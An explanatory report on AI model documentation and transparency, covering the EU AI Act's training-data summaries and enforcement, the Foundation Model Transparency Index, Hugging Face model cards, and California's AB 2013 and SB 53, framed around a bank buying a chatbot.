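The AI Office's template for the public summary has three parts: general facts about the provider, the model and its data; a list of data sources; and how the provider dealt with matters such as copyright reservations and illegal content. It sorts sources into public datasets, private datasets obtained from third parties, material crawled from the web, user data, synthetic data (generated by other models), and anything else. The tick boxes in the Model Documentation Form use the same categories, so a downstream provider can compare the two documents.

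For web material, the provider names the domains that supplied the most content, but does not have to list individual pages or works. A publisher could see whether its website was a major source, but an author could not look up a particular book. For the bank, the summary is mainly background, but if it shows, for example, that the developer trained on users' conversations, the bank would want to ask whether its customers' questions might be used to train the next model.

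### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list. ODI reported that Meta had announced it would not sign because it thought the requirements would stifle innovation. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models many companies download, are not on the list either.

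A provider that refuses to sign the Code of Practice must still comply with Article 53. Until there is a harmonised European standard, it must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". The Commission states that xAI must do this for transparency and copyright. A non-signatory's customers are still entitled to all the information listed in Annex XII, but Article 53 itself sets no 14-day limit for providing it. The software firm could write that limit into its contract if the developer agrees.

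### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not penalise anyone under these rules for the first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it can now demand documents, examine models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office still prefers technical discussions with providers and may use these powers if those discussions are not enough.

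The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* estimates that this would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The 3% ceiling is lower than the 4% in the EU's data protection law, but the Commission imposes these fines itself and does not depend on 27 national regulators.

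Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a formal request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. It must also warn the provider that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer is also punishable.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Commission said the requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). It did not name the companies, but Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*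 that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She said the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal enquiries. The Commission is therefore following up on the public summary, but none of these accounts mentions the information owed to downstream providers.

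The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets a downstream provider report a model provider that it believes has broken the rules, including the duty to give it information. The downstream provider must identify itself, explain why it qualifies to use the channel and give reasons for its complaint. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small firm might still hesitate to accuse a supplier it cannot easily replace. The bank can use the channel only if it builds its own system on the model.

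Checking that the documents are true is harder than checking that they exist. In an open letter in November, several civil society groups argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and evaluation results. They also urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed, which suggests that the Commission had not yet taken these steps.

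Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The software firm should check the model's release date, because a chatbot built on an older model may come with none of these documents until then.

### High-risk systems

The Act regulates systems as well as models, and its heaviest documentation duties fall on makers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. A chatbot that explains fees would probably not count as high-risk, but it probably would if the bank had the firm extend it to decide who gets a mortgage.

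The firm would then have to prepare the technical documentation listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which covers much of what NIST left out of its draft. It would describe how the system's components fit together, which pre-trained models it took from others and how it changed them, how people oversee the system, and how it will monitor performance after release. It would also have to keep signed and dated test reports and state how accurate the system is for the specific groups of people the bank means to use it on. This comes close to the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted from model cards. Where relevant, the firm would also provide what the annex, like Gebru and colleagues, calls "datasheets" on the training data.

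The firm can run the accuracy tests itself, but it cannot write a datasheet for data it has never seen. How much it must say about the developer's original training data depends on how authorities interpret "where relevant", which they have not yet had occasion to decide. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed these duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in general, which would include the mortgage tool, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

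## What do developers disclose in practice?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a team at Stanford and other universities, is one of the few measurements of what AI companies disclose that researchers repeat from year to year. Its "foundation models" are roughly what the AI Act calls general-purpose models. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on their flagship models of mid-2025, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The companies have since replaced those models, and most of the EU and Californian rules came into effect too late to influence the scores.

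### A score out of 100

The index has 100 indicators worth one point each. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company gives the mix of languages in its training text, with a written standard for what counts as an answer. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

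The average final score was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on a model's risks when they build on it, as the software firm does with the bank's chatbot. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

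Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points. Five of the 13 gave the size of the data, and no more than two gave its mix of languages, so the bank would probably not learn how much Polish text its chatbot's model was trained on. Companies also said little about how people use their models (25%) and about the computation used in training (26%). Twelve published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data.

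The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and has since fallen sharply, but the latest figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because most of the indicators changed. Of the 100 indicators, nine are unchanged, 36 are revised and 55 are new. The researchers deliberately made some of them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Fewer companies also wrote their own reports for the index, down from 14 the year before to seven. Companies that write their own reports score about twice as high as the rest, partly because they release information that outsiders could not have found.

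The averages therefore can't show how much transparency fell. Individual answers are better evidence that some companies disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs had said that it trained an earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) but gave no figure for its newer one. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. Meta had given the type and number of its chips but later gave only the type.

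Companies have become more open about when they are withholding information. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google declined to answer 30 and sometimes gave a specific reason, such as that exact compute figures could help competitors work out its methods. Readers can then at least tell that the company has the information and is withholding it.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

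Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so its model cards show what developers disclose when no one requires them to. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of these cards in 2024 and found that only 44.2% of models had one.

A newer and larger survey looks at what the pages contain. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, took the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and ran an OWASP tool that turns each model's page into a bill of materials. They then counted which fields the tool could fill:

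| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risks | 10% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% (19 models) |
| Intended use | 0% |

The last figure can't be right. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), a reading of 18 cards for popular models found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them, including the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. The OWASP tool evidently misses much of what developers write in ordinary prose, and the 17% for limitations may be too low for the same reason. But 12 out of 18 probably overstates how common such sections are, because these cards were more than twice as long as the typical card for a popular model.

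Inconsistent headings probably explain part of the tool's trouble. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face model cards and the documents of five leading laboratories. Usage information appeared under 97 different names. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture and test metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often in a sentence or two, and about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses.

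### Comparing two laboratories

The leading laboratories write far more than this, but each chooses its own subjects. According to Mamirov and colleagues, Google's document for Gemini 3 has detailed sections on training data, architecture and sustainability, while Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covers the risks of autonomous action, studies of the model's inner workings and the model's welfare. The headings in the two documents do not closely match.

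The transparency index allows a closer comparison for the previous generation of models. It covers everything the two companies had made public by 2025, including their cards:

| Item | Anthropic, Claude 4 | Google, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: how the company obtained it | 3 of 12 points | 4 of 12 points |
| Training data: size, languages, subjects | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
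| Evaluation: capability results | Published | Published |
| Evaluation: code and prompts, overlap with training data | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Limits: results of risk tests at release | Published | Below the index's standard |
| Limits: names of outside risk evaluators | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Limits: evidence that safeguards work | Published | Not disclosed |

The bank has almost no information on training data to compare. It has only one side of the comparison on known limits, and the company that reports fewer problems doesn't necessarily have the safer model. The same applies to more recent documents, such as Anthropic's long card for Fable 5 and the Gemini 3.5 Flash card, which lists no limitations of its own.

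Both companies publish capability scores, but a score depends on the test conditions, such as how long an answer the model may give and its "temperature", a setting for how much randomness goes into its choice of words. If one laboratory's model is two points ahead of another's, the lead may come from these settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outside party had reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

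Ratings of the documents deserve similar caution, because the scores are hard to interpret without the list of questions behind them. Mamirov and colleagues had language models search for and grade the documentation of 50 models, at a total cost of less than $3, and xAI scored about 80%. In the Stanford index, it scored 14 out of 100. Mamirov and colleagues gave almost half of the weight to safety tests and severe risks, and only 15% to data. The Stanford index has many more questions about data, computation and the company itself, and it assessed an older xAI model.

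### Whole systems

Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. Much of what a buyer needs to know about an agent is not about its underlying model, for instance which actions the agent can take without asking. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents under six headings: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. A card for a model alone would have no natural place for autonomy and control or for interaction with other systems.

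The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), which drew on public information and correspondence with developers, found plenty of information about what agents can do but little about safety and risk management. Similarly, in the Stanford index, 12 of 13 companies published capability results at release, but only four published risk results. Companies have a commercial reason to publish capability results, while publishing risk results may expose them to lawsuits.

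### Training summaries under the AI Act

The AI Act's requirement to publish a summary of training content should have improved disclosure where it is weakest. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for these summaries in January 2026, five months after the requirement took effect. They found four: for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss model family Apertus, the Polish model Bielik and the image generator Bria. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Some of the missing summaries were not yet due, because older models have until August 2027, but some developers still had no summary when the Commission began enforcing the rules.

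Blankvoort and colleagues graded the four summaries, and a similar file for Microsoft's Phi-4, on 242 points. Each point earned full, half or no credit, and important facts counted for more. Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the template's question about whether publicly available data went into the model with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers were unsure whether Microsoft meant the file as its official summary.

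The bank would have found Bielik's summary the most helpful. Its makers used an optional comment box to describe the Polish legal and administrative texts in the data, and mentioned Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A less detailed summary could also get a high grade. Bria's makers say they used only licensed data, and the template asks relatively little about such data, so a short summary was enough.

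### California's two laws

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, also requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites, with 12 kinds of information, for any system made available since January 2022 (Goodwin (2026)). The law's list includes the sources or owners of the data, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Unlike the AI Act, AB 2013 gives developers no extra time to document older models.

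xAI sued to block it on 29 December 2025. The company argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and compels it to speak, contrary to the US Constitution. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the statute modest on its face, and noted in January that the state had not yet enforced it. On 5 March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had relied on generalisations and hypothetical examples (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The appeal was still drawing briefs in July, when Columbia University's Knight Institute argued for the law in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

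There is little evidence that developers comply with AB 2013. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are "already working to comply", but this does not show that their summaries are complete.

SB 53, the state's law on the most capable models, took effect on the same day. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a thousand times the EU's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. Most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million, as Wilson Sonsini explains. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the two main publications:

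- **Transparency report:** before deploying a new frontier model, every covered developer publishes details such as its intended uses, the kinds of input and output it handles, and restrictions on its use.
- **Frontier AI framework:** each year, large developers publish an account of how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, who is responsible, and how they protect the model from attack. They may redact trade secrets and security details.

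The first document would give the bank a statement of intended uses. The second is about catastrophes, so it would be barely relevant to misquoted fees.

Several companies had published safety frameworks before California's SB 53 required them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on how far they committed to sharing evaluation results, and the scores ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, while Google DeepMind, which made no commitment to publish its results, scored 43%. There seems to be no comparable measurement since SB 53 took effect. The law was still in force in July 2026, when National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) set out duties running into 2027. There is no clear sign that the state has amended it or that federal law has overridden it.

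### Do the documents work?

Disclosure helps the bank only if somebody reads the documents, their contents are true, and somebody checks. The evidence on whether anyone reads them is mostly indirect. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that more popular models and datasets on Hugging Face tend to have more complete cards. Users may prefer well-documented models, but it could equally be that popular models come from organisations with the staff to write good cards. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, who wanted this information. Nearly all the technical evaluators were concerned about being able to rerun a test. The policy specialists had little time and wanted clear conclusions, which is an argument against relying on a 319-page card.

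The large surveys are a poor measure of accuracy because they mostly count whether a fact is present. In the Stanford index, a false figure for training data would earn the same point as a true one unless the researchers noticed the error. Comparing independent reports of the same test is a better check, but Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 sets of results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. In a broader count of all pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% did. Differences in test settings could account for many of these gaps, so the gaps don't prove that anyone misreported, but they do show that published scores are less reliable than they look.

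Critics of standard forms argue that they invite box-ticking, where a company fills every field and reveals nothing. The answer in the Phi-4 file is a fair example. Erfan and colleagues found a description in nearly all of their 97,940 records, but only 211 had one with real content. Because software generated those records and may have supplied the filler, this is weaker evidence about developers than it first appears. The finding is still strong evidence against judging documents by the number of filled fields. Forms also take time, and Reuel and colleagues point out that developers have been slow to adopt earlier checklists that they had to complete by hand.

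A shared form assigns no grades, but it lets readers see which fields are empty. Because the EU template has a section on user data, Blankvoort and colleagues could see that the Phi-4 file lacked one. Wan and colleagues had asked about data size in two consecutive years, so they could show that AI21 Labs had stopped disclosing it. In *Evaluation Cards*, the gap between developers and outside testers emerged only once the researchers had put results from many sources into one format.

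The reply is more convincing when the questions are narrow. When Wan and colleagues gave companies stricter definitions and sample answers, the disclosures became more specific and easier to compare. An open text box makes it much easier for a company to write only that it follows all relevant laws. Even a good form, though, can reveal only what is missing. If the languages field is empty, the bank knows to ask the software firm about Polish before signing, but if the firm reports that the chatbot answers 95% of Polish questions correctly, the bank still has to test it with some Polish questions of its own.
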